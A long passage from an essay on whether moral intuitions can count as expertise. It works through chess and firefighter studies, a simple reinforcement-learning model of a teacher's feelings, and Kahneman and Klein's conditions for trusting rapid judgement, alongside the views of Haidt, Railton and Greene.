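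The best evidence comes from chess, where psychologists can measure both players' skill and what they remember. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed three players, ranging from a novice to a master, positions for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. They used long pauses to identify the boundaries between remembered groups of pieces, or chunks. Strong players do far better at this task than weak ones, but Gobet (1996) notes that this advantage does not extend to pieces arranged at random. Masters therefore owe their performance to patterns stored from real games, not to better general memory.

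Kahneman and Klein give the usual estimate that a chess master can immediately recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. Researchers estimated this number indirectly. They assumed that a player can hold only about half a dozen chunks in mind at once, then calculated how many patterns a master would need to have stored to recall as much as masters do.

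Dennis Holding objected that the number of chunks would be much smaller if one chunk could serve for both white and black pieces, or for the same formation anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this idea by reflecting positions from left to right, which preserves every relation of attack and defence but moves the pieces to different squares. A computer program that had learned chunks from grandmasters' games recalled on average 65.4 per cent of the pieces in normal positions, but only 53.3 per cent in mirrored ones. Human players also did worse with mirrored positions. Gobet and Simon concluded that each chunk is a specific pattern in a specific place, which supports the larger estimate.

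We cannot apply these figures to moral judgement, because it is unclear what would count as one moral pattern. But if moral recognition is similarly specific, the teacher's skill may be narrower than it feels to her. She may have learned to recognise shame in eleven-year-olds at their desks but be noticeably worse at spotting it in the staff room.

### Trying out one option

An officer in charge at a fire may have only seconds to decide, less time than a chess player often has. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents, and identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. At 127 of these points, the commander recognised the situation as typical and took the usual action. There were signs that a commander had compared options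 in fewer than 12 per cent of cases, although the researchers had initially hypothesised that commanders under pressure would compare only two options.

The commanders told the interviewers that they never made decisions. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, recalls asking one of them why he had taken his hoses into a burning house instead of working from outside. He said he obviously had to go in, because attacking the fire from outside would have spread it deeper into the house. He could give a good reason for going in, but it had never occurred to him that there was anything to decide.

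Klein calls the process recognition-primed decision and describes three levels of it. At the first and simplest, the commander recognises a typical situation, and with it what to expect and what to do. At the second, events violate his expectations and he looks for another explanation. At the third, he checks a course of action by imagining carrying it out. He goes ahead if it works, modifies it if it does not, and replaces it only if he cannot fix it. He is looking for the first option that will work, not necessarily the best one.

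A firefighter led his men into a house and directed water at what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the room was becoming very hot and very quiet. He didn't know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the source of the fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues infer that he had noticed a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together. If so, experience can enable someone to sense trouble without knowing what it is. A teacher may similarly sense that something is wrong in a lesson well before she knows whom it is hurting.

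These findings rely on memories, some of them years old. The researchers inferred many of the decision points themselves, sometimes had to suggest the alternatives that a commander had supposedly passed over, and did not formally test whether two people would classify a decision the same way. But they first asked for evidence of deliberate comparison and turned to other descriptions only when they found none, so their questions were biased against the result they obtained. They were studying how commanders decide and did not try to establish whether the decisions were correct.

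The teacher can use the same method to decide what to do. She may first think of interrupting the lesson, then imagine the whole class turning to look at the boy, and decide to speak to him afterwards instead. This tests her plan but not her verdict that the joke was cruel. To test the verdict, she would have to imagine the scene differently, for example with a boy who enjoys being teased, and ask whether the joke still seemed cruel.

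### A value learned by repetition

Recognition explains how the teacher knows what kind of scene she is watching, but not why the scene feels bad. Reinforcement learning, a body of theory that computer scientists and neuroscientists share, offers a simple explanation. For an act in a certain kind of situation, the learner keeps a single number, V, and corrects it after each experience:

V ← V + α(r − V)

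Here r is the reward, which is negative when things go badly. The difference r − V measures how much the result differed from what the learner expected, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference she adds to her old value. Let V be the teacher's feeling about making fun of a pupil in front of the class. She starts with no feeling either way, so V = 0. Let α = 0.2, and let r = −1 each time she sees a pupil humiliated.

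| Humiliation witnessed | V before | r − V | V after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Second | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.36 |
| Third | −0.36 | −0.64 | −0.488 |
| Tenth | −0.866 | −0.134 | −0.893 |

The first case changes the teacher's feeling, V, by 0.2 and the tenth changes it by less than 0.03, because by then she expects what she sees. After n cases V is −(1 − 0.8ⁿ), which approaches −1 as n grows. A trainee who starts at zero feels nothing at a joke that makes the teacher wince.

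This is called model-free learning because the learner needs no model of why the act is good or bad. She keeps only the number, with no record of the ten pupils or what hurt them. Suppose one kind of joke slightly hurts every pupil (r = −0.5 each time), while another devastates half of them (r = −1) and leaves the rest untouched (r = 0). In the long run, V stays at or near −0.5 for both. The teacher would wince equally at each, although the appropriate responses may be quite different.

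She also unlearns gradually, so if she moves to a school where such jokes do no harm (r = 0), she will still object to them for a while. Her V of −0.89 shrinks to −0.71 after one joke, −0.57 after two and −0.46 after three.

Values can also spread backwards to earlier events. In a simple version, the learner adds to the reward in the equation the value of the situation she reaches next. *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) describes a rat that finds cheese after turning right out of a red room. Turning right there comes to feel good. Reaching the red room then becomes rewarding, so the rat starts to feel good about the turn that leads there from a blue room. By chaining such feelings, it can find its way through a maze without any idea of where it is going. In the same way, the teacher might come to wince at her colleague's pause before the joke.

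The equation was designed for a learner's own acts and rewards, but the teacher is watching somebody else. To apply it to her, we have to assume that the boy's distress affects her like a punishment, and that seeing an act evokes the feeling she has about doing it herself. The equation also doesn't restrict r to morally relevant events. If her older colleagues had sneered whenever she objected to a joke, their sneers would have trained her just as effectively. Whether a learned value is accurate therefore depends on the cases and the rewards, not on the equation.

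### The sated rat

In model-based learning, a learner instead works out what an act is likely to cause and how good or bad that would be. In Greene's example, a rat that has built a mental map of a maze by exploring it can use the map to find a new route when someone blocks the old one. In the simplest version, the learner calculates the value of an act by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value and adding up the results.

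Suppose the teacher believes that a joke about a boy's stammer has a 90 per cent chance of humiliating him, and she gives humiliation a value of −1 and any other result a value of 0. The calculated value of the joke is −0.9, close to the −0.89 her habit would have produced after ten cases. In an ordinary lesson, we could not tell from her verdict which kind of learning produced it. If she then hears that the boy and her colleague rehearsed the joke together, the chance of humiliation falls almost to zero and the calculated value rises almost to 0, but her habitual value stays at −0.89.

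Psychologists use a change of this kind to find out which sort of learning guides an animal. Cushman (2013), whose description Greene quotes, explains the procedure. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter takes the rat out of the apparatus, feeds it until it loses interest in food, and puts it back. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing the lever again, even though it no longer wants the food. A model-free learner would behave like this because it has attached a value to pressing the lever, and filling its stomach has not changed that value.

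The procedure is called devaluation. Experimenters usually make sure that pressing produces nothing during the test, as in the mouse experiments in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026). If food arrived, the animal could learn then that it no longer wanted the food, and the test would measure how fast it learned instead of what was guiding it.

Long practice can turn a purposeful act into a habit, but it does not always do so. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a finding by Adams, since replicated, that moderately trained rats respond to devaluation of a reward and overtrained rats do not. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats that had eaten their fill pressed less after a single training session, but with further training being full no longer reduced their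 pressing. However, in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, animals that pressed a lever for alcohol still responded to devaluation after at least a hundred sessions, although individuals varied.

If moral judgement works similarly, experience can make judgements harder to revise, a drawback that people who value experience tend to overlook. A newcomer who has to think about how a joke will affect a child may change her judgement as soon as she hears that the child wrote it, while someone with twenty years' practice may find that her feeling stays the same.

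### Bad acts and bad outcomes

Cushman proposes that this distinction explains the conflict between feeling and calculation in moral dilemmas better than the usual contrast between emotion and reason. Ayars (2016) explains that a person considering pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others attaches positive value to an outcome, the five lives saved, and negative value to an action, the push. Both sides of the conflict involve feeling. People in many cultures judge pushing the man to be worse than diverting the trolley with a switch, but very few can justify the difference. This is to be expected on the model-free account, because pushing people from heights has often had bad results, whereas most people have had no bad experiences with switches.

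Ayars's *Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Explain Deontological Moral Judgment?* raises objections to the proposal. People learn to find many actions aversive without thinking them wrong. The teacher, for example, may shudder at the thought of unblocking a drain without thinking it wrong to do so. A moral verdict must therefore involve more than a negative V. The theory also predicts that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgements, other things being equal, and there is little evidence that they do.

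Ayars's remaining objection is that the theory does not easily explain why intentions matter. A deliberate joke and a slip of the tongue may hurt a boy equally, yet most people judge the joker more harshly. The teacher may have learned a separate value for deliberate mockery, but only if she could already distinguish what people intend from what they cause, and the simple equation does not explain how she learned to do that.

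Shaun Nichols, in *Rational Rules* (2021), offers a different account of how people learn moral rules. He argues that a few examples can be good evidence for a rule, because the absence of other kinds of example is also evidence. Suppose a new pupil is trying to work out whether a school forbids only dropping litter or also forbids walking past litter that someone else has dropped. Suppose also that dropping litter makes up four in ten of the acts the wider rule would forbid, and that teachers rebuke offenders at random. The chance that the first three rebukes would all be for dropping litter is 0.064 (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) under the wider rule and 1 under the narrower rule. Three such rebukes therefore favour the narrower rule by about sixteen to one.

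After three cases, a model-free learner with a learning rate of α = 0.2 is less than halfway to her final value, while this pupil already has a rule he can apply to crisps, paper or anything else he might drop. With practice, he may come to apply it without thinking. In experiments by Nichols and his colleagues, adults who saw a few violations of an unfamiliar rule drew inferences much like the pupil's.

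On this account the pupil's quick verdict comes from a rational inference, whether or not he was conscious of making it. The inference gives him evidence about which rule the school enforces, but no evidence that the school is right to enforce it. The schoolmaster who despises the families across the river might have inferred his village's rules just as competently.

### Where the reasoning happens

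Haidt is the best-known sceptic about the role of reasoning in moral judgement. Lacewing's *Expert moral intuition and its development* sets out Haidt's social intuitionist model, on which, in the vast majority of cases, people judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. Their arguments persuade others mainly by triggering new intuitions. People also pick up intuitions from their group without hearing any argument. Haidt allows that reasoning can overturn an intuition, but thinks this is rare and likely only when the intuition is weak and the person reasons well. Even then, the old intuition may still influence what the person does. If he is right, the teacher who mentions the late laugh in the staff room may have thought of that reason only after she had made up her mind.

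Darcia Narvaez, a developmental psychologist, agrees with Haidt that intuition is central and that virtue is a kind of expertise. She thinks moral experts have organised knowledge of social situations that readily comes to mind, and that they acquire it through guided practice, much like other experts. But she gives reasoning a larger role than Haidt does, because people often have to balance the claims of a child, a colleague and themselves, and because they can deliberately seek experiences that will change how they react. For instance, the teacher could spend a week shadowing the boy. Haidt would also recommend such measures, but he takes the need for them as evidence that reasoning has little direct influence.

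The dispute between Haidt and Narvaez is partly about words. They agree that imagining another person's point of view can change a verdict. Haidt describes this as a new intuition competing with the old one, while Narvaez thinks that seeking out the other point of view and resolving the conflict is an achievement of reason. They also disagree about a matter of fact, which is how often people do this in ordinary life. Lacewing notes that Haidt and a colleague have conceded that existing evidence cannot determine the precise roles of intuition and reasoning, and that many of the experiments use contrived situations. He reports that both sides think diary studies could help.

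In *Educated Intuitions* (2012), Hanno Sauer accepts that moral judgements are automatic and that conscious reasoning often follows them, but argues that they can still be based on reason because earlier reasoning has educated the intuitions. The teacher might have concluded in her third year, after a long conversation with a miserable pupil, that a child's laughter does not show he is happy, since laughing along may be his only way out. She then reminded herself of this in lesson after lesson, until laughter no longer reassured her and she did not need the reminder. A psychologist who timed her verdict now would find no reasoning in it, because she did the reasoning twenty years earlier.

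Sauer's account shows that an automatic verdict can have a rational history, but such a verdict can still become a mere habit, just as the overtrained rat may once have pressed the lever for the food but now presses it out of habit. Sauer therefore also needs to claim that people maintain their intuitions by noticing when a trained reaction no longer fits and correcting it. How well they do this is an empirical question, and Haidt would expect them mostly to defend the reaction instead.

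In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Peter Railton (2014) argues that intelligence may be present in the feeling itself. Brain research suggests to him that emotion is a flexible learning system, rather than a set of buttons that situations push. The system builds up and revises a detailed sense of what is good and bad in a person's surroundings, and he calls the result attunement. In his main example, which Greene retells, a defence lawyer has presented overwhelming evidence but increasingly senses that she is losing the jury. She abandons her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling drew on a wide range of past experience that she could only dimly grasp at the time, and she used it thoughtfully.

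The lawyer is fictional, but Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, also cites evidence from rats. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, activity in its mental map traces both the paths it has taken and short cuts it has never tried. When it later reaches a fork, activity in the map spreads ahead along each branch in turn. If the rat chooses one branch and does not hear the expected click of the food tray, the activity can shift to the other branch, and the rat turns back. This process is very quick but uses a model of what leads to what, so a rapid judgement need not come from a model-free habit. Railton suggests that people learn about other people in a similar way, by building general models of causes and values, and need no special moral faculty to do so.

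James Woodward and John Allman reach a related conclusion in *Moral Intuition* (2007). They treat moral intuitions as a kind of social intuition, which guides people through fast and uncertain dealings with one another, and connect them with brain areas such as the insula and the orbitofrontal cortex. Learning shapes these intuitions. Conscious reasoning can handle only a few considerations at a time, so a teacher's intuition may reflect more of what is happening in a classroom than the teacher could put into an argument.

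Greene accepts most of what Railton says about learning, and calls their disagreement one of emphasis. But he distinguishes between flexibility while an intuition is forming and flexibility when a person uses it. Many varied experiences may have shaped our horror at pushing the man off the footbridge. When we decide what to do, we can override that horror, but we cannot make it go away. Greene also allows that some moral intuitions may be model-based, like a rat's sense of direction. He doubts that this would make them very flexible, because conscious thought cannot alter an unconscious model. For example, if the grammar of English changed tomorrow, the newly correct sentences would still sound wrong.

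Greene is right about the teacher if the scene still looks like a humiliation to her after she hears about the rehearsal. Her impression then has the rigidity he describes, however much wisdom went into forming it. If the scene no longer looks that way to her, whatever produced her impression was taking account of what the joke did to the boy.

### Two siblings and a reckless night

The same question arises over Haidt's story of a brother and sister who have sex once, which resembles a devaluation experiment. Contraception, secrecy and a happy ending remove the bad outcomes, but people still condemn the act, just as a rat that is full keeps pressing the lever for food.

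Railton replies that the story does not remove every reason to object. As Greene reports his argument, the siblings were in effect playing Russian roulette with their relationship. They were lucky that it ended well, and the happy ending does not show that they were entitled to expect it. Someone who says "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong" may therefore be responding to the risk the siblings took, which is a real feature of the case.

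This is a good reason to condemn the siblings, but it may not be why people condemn them. One could test this by varying the risk. If people judged siblings who had grown up apart and had no relationship to lose much less harshly, the risk would probably be affecting their verdict. If the verdict stayed exactly the same, Railton would have justified it with a reason that played no part in producing it, which is what Haidt accuses ordinary people of doing.

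The risk also seems to support a milder verdict than the one people give. Two old friends who sleep together may be risking their friendship, and we might well call them foolish, but few of us would call them immoral. Railton could answer that a person has more to lose with a brother than with a friend. That may be true, but the greater risk would also have to explain the disgust.

A simple history of reward and punishment is not a promising explanation either. Most people who condemn the siblings have never committed incest and seen it end badly, so they have had no series of experiences that could have lowered V. They may have picked up the reaction from those around them or inferred a rule from remarks about what families do. Haidt gives more weight to innate dispositions. These explanations are compatible, and none of them involves people learning that incest is wrong by observing its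 effects.

### Reasons a judge cannot state

People can have reasons for a judgement that they cannot state. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. The researchers took them through particular incidents in detail instead of asking for general explanations, which experts often get wrong. In this way they identified a range of specific signs that the nurses had been responding to. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a course for new staff.

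A similar interview might reveal what the teacher noticed about the boy. But the late laugh is only a sign that the joke shamed him, and the shaming is what made the joke wrong, if it was wrong. A nurse need only respond to the signs of infection, but we may want a moral judge to respond to what makes an act wrong, and not only to things that usually accompany it.

We could check this without asking the teacher for her reasons. Suppose she watches another boy who laughs late because he is slow to get jokes, and who is plainly enjoying himself. If she winces, she is responding to the late laugh. If she does not wince at him, but does wince when a mortified girl laughs promptly, her verdict depends on the shame and not on the timing of the laugh. We can then reasonably say that she responds to the reason, even if she cannot state it.

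This is enough for Sauer and Railton to reject the idea that inarticulate judgements are blind. Haidt can accept it for some judgements while insisting that many others would fail the test. Passing the test does not show that the teacher's verdict is correct. The schoolmaster might respond just as consistently to signs of insolence in children from across the river. A skilled interviewer could help him say exactly what he responds to, but his reason would still be a bad one.

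## When training makes rapid judgement reliable

The schoolmaster who has spent thirty years finding insolence in children from across the river has had more practice than the teacher, and he judges just as quickly. If we trust her and not him, practice can't be the reason. The best-known account of what else a judge needs comes from Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitions turned out to be wrong, while Klein had spent much of his promoting the intuitions of experts such as fire commanders. After several years of discussion, they mostly agreed about when to trust an expert.

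### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for skilled intuition. The judge's surroundings must contain valid cues, which are features reliably associated with the fact she wants to know. She must also have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building very probably shows some early sign that it is about to collapse. A share that is about to rise probably shows no sign that the public can see, because buyers would already have pushed up the price. We therefore have more reason to trust an experienced fire commander's intuition that a floor will collapse than an experienced trader's intuition that a share will rise.

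A cue can be valid without being certain. Good poker players lose many hands that they were right to play, but their skill still improves their results. By contrast, Philip Tetlock found that highly educated and experienced experts were no better at long-range political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, which lacks regularities that anyone could learn.

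Suppose the teacher's colleagues make 100 jokes about pupils in a year, and 20 of them are humiliating. A late laugh follows 16 of the 20 humiliating jokes and 8 of the 80 harmless ones, so two in three late laughs follow a humiliating joke. Now suppose she had trained in a harsher school, where 50 jokes in 100 are humiliating and late laughs follow the same proportion of each kind of joke. There, 40 of the 45 late laughs, or nearly nine in ten, would follow a humiliating joke. The validity of the cue therefore depends on the school. If she trusts a late laugh as much in the gentler school as she learned to in the harsher one, she will often judge that a harmless joke was humiliating.

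The two conditions are connected because, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Even a judge who has learned the right cues may use them inconsistently. The teacher, for example, may judge differently on a Friday afternoon. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out from each clinician's answers how much weight that person gave to each part of the test, then applied those weights to new patients by formula. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it used the weights in the same way every time.

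People can't tell how good their judgement is from how sure they feel. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how the man would do in combat. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as sure about individual candidates. He called this the illusion of validity.

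Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, not on how good it is. The boy's late laugh, red face and restless hands all fit humiliation, but all three might come from having thirty classmates turn to look at him. In that case, the teacher is counting one weak sign three times.

### Experts at part of the job

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had looked mainly at people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers had concentrated on fields with static subject matter, such as physics. Kahneman and Klein report that his review of the evidence sorted professions as follows.

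| Performance of experienced people | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks and poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

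The good performers tend to have predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, good feedback and, Shanteau added, objects that do not change during examination. Moral judgement looks more like the work in the second row, because it concerns how people behave. Court judges, whose work is perhaps the closest to it, are in that row. Their place there is only weak evidence about their sense of justice, however, because a researcher can score a judge's prediction that a defendant will reoffend much more easily than her view of what he deserves.

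In the mixed row, auditors who are expert with hard data, such as the sums a firm's customers owe it, may do much less well with hints of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. They add that neither professionals nor their observers can easily tell where the skill ends. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will sell its products and have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap, yet feel equally sure of both judgements. Weather forecasters and engineers seem less prone to this mistake. They typically refuse to give opinions outside their field, and they work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error.

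The teacher's expertise is very likely fractionated too. She may be excellent at telling when a child is ashamed, less good at telling what a colleague intended, and untested at judging how much blame the colleague deserves. But she experiences all three judgements as a single impression, with one degree of confidence.

### Experience that makes a judge worse

Early in the twentieth century, a physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue. Because he did not wash his hands, he was giving his patients the disease he predicted. Kahneman and Klein take the story from Robin Hogarth, who borrowed it from Lewis Thomas. Hogarth calls environments "wicked" when people are likely to learn wrong intuitions in them.

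The physician had plenty of practice and clear feedback, and his predictions tended to come true. A reliabilist who looked only at his success rate would have to call his beliefs justified, so a reliabilist should also ask why he succeeded. Having him write down his predictions without touching the patients would have shown that his success depended on touching them.

The schoolmaster creates his own evidence in much the same way. Because he expects insolence from the children from across the river, he speaks sharply to them before they have done anything. They answer sullenly, and he concludes that he was right. The teacher runs a similar risk when she takes a boy aside and asks, with a worried face, whether the joke upset him, because he may decide only then that it must have.

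Missing feedback can mislead her as well. In the head's record, pupils confirmed 18 of the 20 humiliations she reported, or 90 per cent. But she asks questions only when something has struck her. If colleagues humiliated 60 pupils in that time, she caught only 18 of them, or 30 per cent. She would not learn this from experience, because nobody asked the pupils she overlooked.

### What moral feedback is evidence of

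When a nurse suspects an infection, a blood test can later show whether she was right. There is no such test for cruelty, so the teacher can learn to recognise wrongdoing the way the nurse learned to recognise infection only if something else shows which judgements were correct.

The victim's reaction comes first, and people seem well equipped to learn from it. Railton cites research in which adults who witness another person's pain show a distress-like response within 60 to 400 milliseconds, soon followed by responses that researchers associate with taking another perspective. A victim's face and what he says afterwards are good evidence of how he feels, although a boy who laughs along is hiding some of his feelings. A victim's reaction is weaker evidence that anyone has wronged him. Someone who learned only from visible hurt would come to condemn honest marking because it can make a pupil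 cry, and would overlook a teacher who secretly marks a pupil down out of dislike.

Suppose instead that the boy stops volunteering answers and is still silent a year later. His silence is evidence that the joke did lasting harm, and, as Railton observes, every major ethical tradition treats harm as relevant to moral judgement. A consequentialist would add that if we knew all the effects, we would know whether the act was wrong. But the teacher seldom learns what becomes of a pupil, and she never learns what would have become of him without the joke. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback that psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get on their long-term judgements as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", and the teacher's feedback is no better. Luck also distorts feedback. A man who drives home drunk and hits nobody may conclude that it is safe to do it again.

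A person who regrets an act feels that he should not have done it, but that feeling depends on his values, which may be wrong. If the colleague lies awake over his joke, that is evidence that the joke conflicts with something he values. The schoolmaster may feel ashamed that he once let a child from across the river off with a smile, and his shame will make him harsher next time. Regret is more informative when it goes against a person's upbringing, because the upbringing is then less likely to have produced it.

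Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, gives such inner signals a larger role. He argues that when moderately virtuous people have an ethical emotion that does not fit the situation, they often get warning signs, such as a bad feeling about the emotion, an odd mood or other people's behaviour. Someone who learns to notice these signs can form reliable beliefs from unreliable emotions. Hutton is more hopeful than Kahneman and Klein, who think that even experts are poor at detecting the inner patterns that would show where a judgement came from. Other people's behaviour may help when introspection fails. But Hutton's claim is about moderately virtuous people, and the schoolmaster may have no warning signs.

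Criticism can draw attention to things that a person's own feelings miss. Setman argues, in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, that practices such as blame are one of the main ways in which people become attuned to reasons over time. A rebuke can influence a colleague in two ways. It may simply be unpleasant, which will discourage the act whether or not the critic is right. It may also contain a reason ("he has been practising that sentence with his mother all week"), which the colleague can check and weigh. The reason is evidence about the act, and would be just as good if the critic had mentioned it kindly, whereas the unpleasantness is evidence only that somebody objects. Criticism also depends on who feels free to complain, and a colleague hears from other teachers and confident parents but hardly ever from the boy.

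That leaves the agreement of peers. Researchers in Klein's tradition often identify experts by asking their colleagues, but they also want evidence that the colleagues' opinion reflects objective success. When firefighters say that a fire would not have spread so far under a different captain, the damage is there to see. When teachers agree that a joke was cruel, their agreement is mainly evidence that they share a standard. It is better evidence that the standard is right if they formed their views separately, and much weaker if they all learned from the same older colleague.

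People therefore get much better feedback about what hurts others than about what is wrong. In a small school where children will talk to her, the teacher may come close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for judging shame. To judge that a joke is wrong, she also needs something such as the principle that nobody should hurt a child for a laugh. If the principle is true, her skill at recognising hurt will make her verdicts on such jokes fairly reliable. But she cannot learn from experience of hurt whether the principle is true, or what to do when it conflicts with another. If she could spare the boy only by humiliating her colleague in front of the class, both would suffer, and she could not tell from their faces which of them had the better claim.

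### Representative cases and the right trainer

Greene says that learning produces good intuitions only if it has good data and a good trainer. Good data are a sufficiently representative set of cases, and what counts as representative depends on what the learner will have to do later. In Greene's example, learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone adequately for the Mediterranean but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. Similarly, the teacher who moved from the harsher school to the gentler one had poor data for the new school, although the same data were fine for the old one.

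Greene uses "trainer" for whatever supplies the evaluative feedback, whether or not it is a person. He requires this feedback to match the values of the people who will finally judge the results. He imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it cannot detect. Each meal is rewarding but brings the rat closer to death. More meals, or more varied ones, will not help, because eating the poisoned food is still rewarding.

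A learner in this position can fully satisfy Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Imagine a school where teachers gather at break and retell the day's jokes about pupils. Someone jokes about a stammer several times a week, and the others always laugh within a second. The cues are valid, and the feedback is quick and clear. A newcomer will become very good at predicting what will make her colleagues laugh, and may mistake this skill for a sense of what is harmless.

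We can put the teacher in this school at the start of her career, keeping the same learning rule and rate and changing only the reward. She watches her colleagues instead of the pupil and registers their laughter as +1. After ten jokes, her feeling about the jokes is 0.893, as strong as the aversion she acquired in her own school but opposite in sign. She smiles where she would have winced. She judges just as quickly and confidently, and if a colleague objects, she thinks he lacks a sense of humour.

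Noticing the pupils' shame now and then would not be enough either. Suppose she hears laughter after every joke but notices the pupil's shame after one in four, so that the total reward is 0 for that joke and +1 for each of the other three. Her feeling will eventually hover around 0.75, which means she will still feel good about humiliating children, though a little less than before.

Greene's second requirement raises a difficulty because the feedback must match the values that "we" hold, whoever we are. In the schoolmaster's village, his neighbours will judge the results, and the training he got from his elders matches the neighbours' values very well, so by that standard he had a good trainer. Greene's own example allows for this, since what makes a fish worth catching depends on whether one wants to eat it, sell it or enjoy the struggle. We can use his requirement to explain how training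 fails to serve a given set of values, but we need some other standard to say that the schoolmaster's values are themselves bad.

### Railton and Greene on how far to trust moral intuition

Railton offers a standard for moral learning that does not depend on choosing a moral theory. He thinks that people who take a moral point of view, whatever else they disagree about, aim at judgements that are impartial, general and consistent, do not rest on anybody's special authority, guide what they think and do, and take account of harm and benefit to everyone affected. Learning counts as moral learning to the extent that it produces such judgements. The schoolmaster's contempt fails this standard because it would vanish if the same child gave the same answer but lived on the schoolmaster's side of the river.

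Railton is optimistic because children seem to move towards such judgements without anyone drilling them. In experiments by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues, infants watched one puppet struggle up a hill while another helped or hindered it, and they reliably preferred the helper. By eight months they preferred a puppet that hindered a hinderer. By the age of three or four, children in many cultures treat harming someone as more serious than breaking a social rule, and will resist hurting others even when an adult in authority makes a new rule permitting it. Most parents have probably never explicitly rewarded them for drawing this distinction. From about the age of six, some children in meat-eating families refuse to eat meat, even though their family's approval would have trained them to eat it. They usually give the animals' suffering as their reason.

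These children are the best evidence that moral learning can be more than absorbing other people's approval. They do not show that it usually is, and Railton does not claim so. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* he wrote that statistical learning and empathy "are not magic" and give only defeasible justification. If a person's experience has been impoverished, unrepresentative or biased, her responses will be too. In his later article he adds that everybody is born into a particular family and place in society, which skews the sample from the beginning. He notes that children do not seem to have fully established implicit biases until about the age of six, and that members of a stigmatised group often hold the same negative stereotypes of it as everyone else. Favouritism towards one's own group could hardly explain the stereotypes, but learning from a society in which others look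 down on that group could.

People should in principle be able to unlearn what they have learned, and Railton thinks that the research on prejudice supports this. Contact between groups reduces bias most effectively when their members work towards a common goal and take one another's perspective, rather than merely seeing more of one another. The example of the laughing staff room suggests that this is because taking the pupil's perspective changes the reward the teacher learns from, while more exposure only adds cases. If she began to feel each pupil's shame as −1 and to ignore the laughter, three more jokes would bring her feeling from 0.893 to just below zero. Three hundred more jokes would leave her as cheerful as ever if she went on listening only to her colleagues.

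Greene accepts Railton's account of the limits and thinks he should have begun with them. He thinks our intuitions are fairly good at the problems of life within a group, where we are tempted to put ourselves before others and have had a lifetime of relevant cases and feedback. They are much worse at disputes between groups, each with its own common sense. On climate change or abortion, a sophisticated learner may just learn which opinion their own group rewards. Railton's lawyer won over a jury by sensing its mood, a skill learned from what had persuaded earlier juries. Greene replies that a prosecutor who had learned the same skill equally well could play on that jury's prejudices and convict an innocent man.

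He also argues that when moral intuitions conflict, at least half of them must be wrong. This holds when opinion divides evenly, as when two people contradict each other. But if nine people in ten condemn an act and the tenth approves, perhaps only the tenth is wrong. A better argument for distrust is that both sides learned by the same kind of process, so neither can cite the quality of that process in its own favour.

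Railton and Greene agree that attitudes to gay marriage changed rapidly. Railton credits the change to people's discovering that they already shared their lives with gay relatives, friends and colleagues. Greene finds this very plausible but suspects that the case is unusual. Gay people are routinely born into families that are hostile to them, so those families can learn from experience with their own members. White parents with strong racial prejudices, by contrast, will not unexpectedly find that they have a Black child. If Greene is right, learning corrects a group's prejudices more readily when they harm some of its own members than when they harm only outsiders.

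It may be unclear which kind of problem one is facing. A joke in a classroom looks like everyday life within a group, but the boy may see the teachers as a separate group with its own common sense about what pupils can take.

Greene also distrusts our intuitions about unusual hypothetical cases. We learned to recoil from violence because it nearly always has bad results, but in the footbridge dilemma the push is stipulated to have the best possible result. Greene compares this to training us in one maze and testing us in another, and concludes that our horror is no evidence that pushing is wrong. He says the same about imaginary societies in which slavery maximises happiness. To show how far these are from any society we know, he asks whether you would agree to be a slave for half your life in order to own one for the other half.

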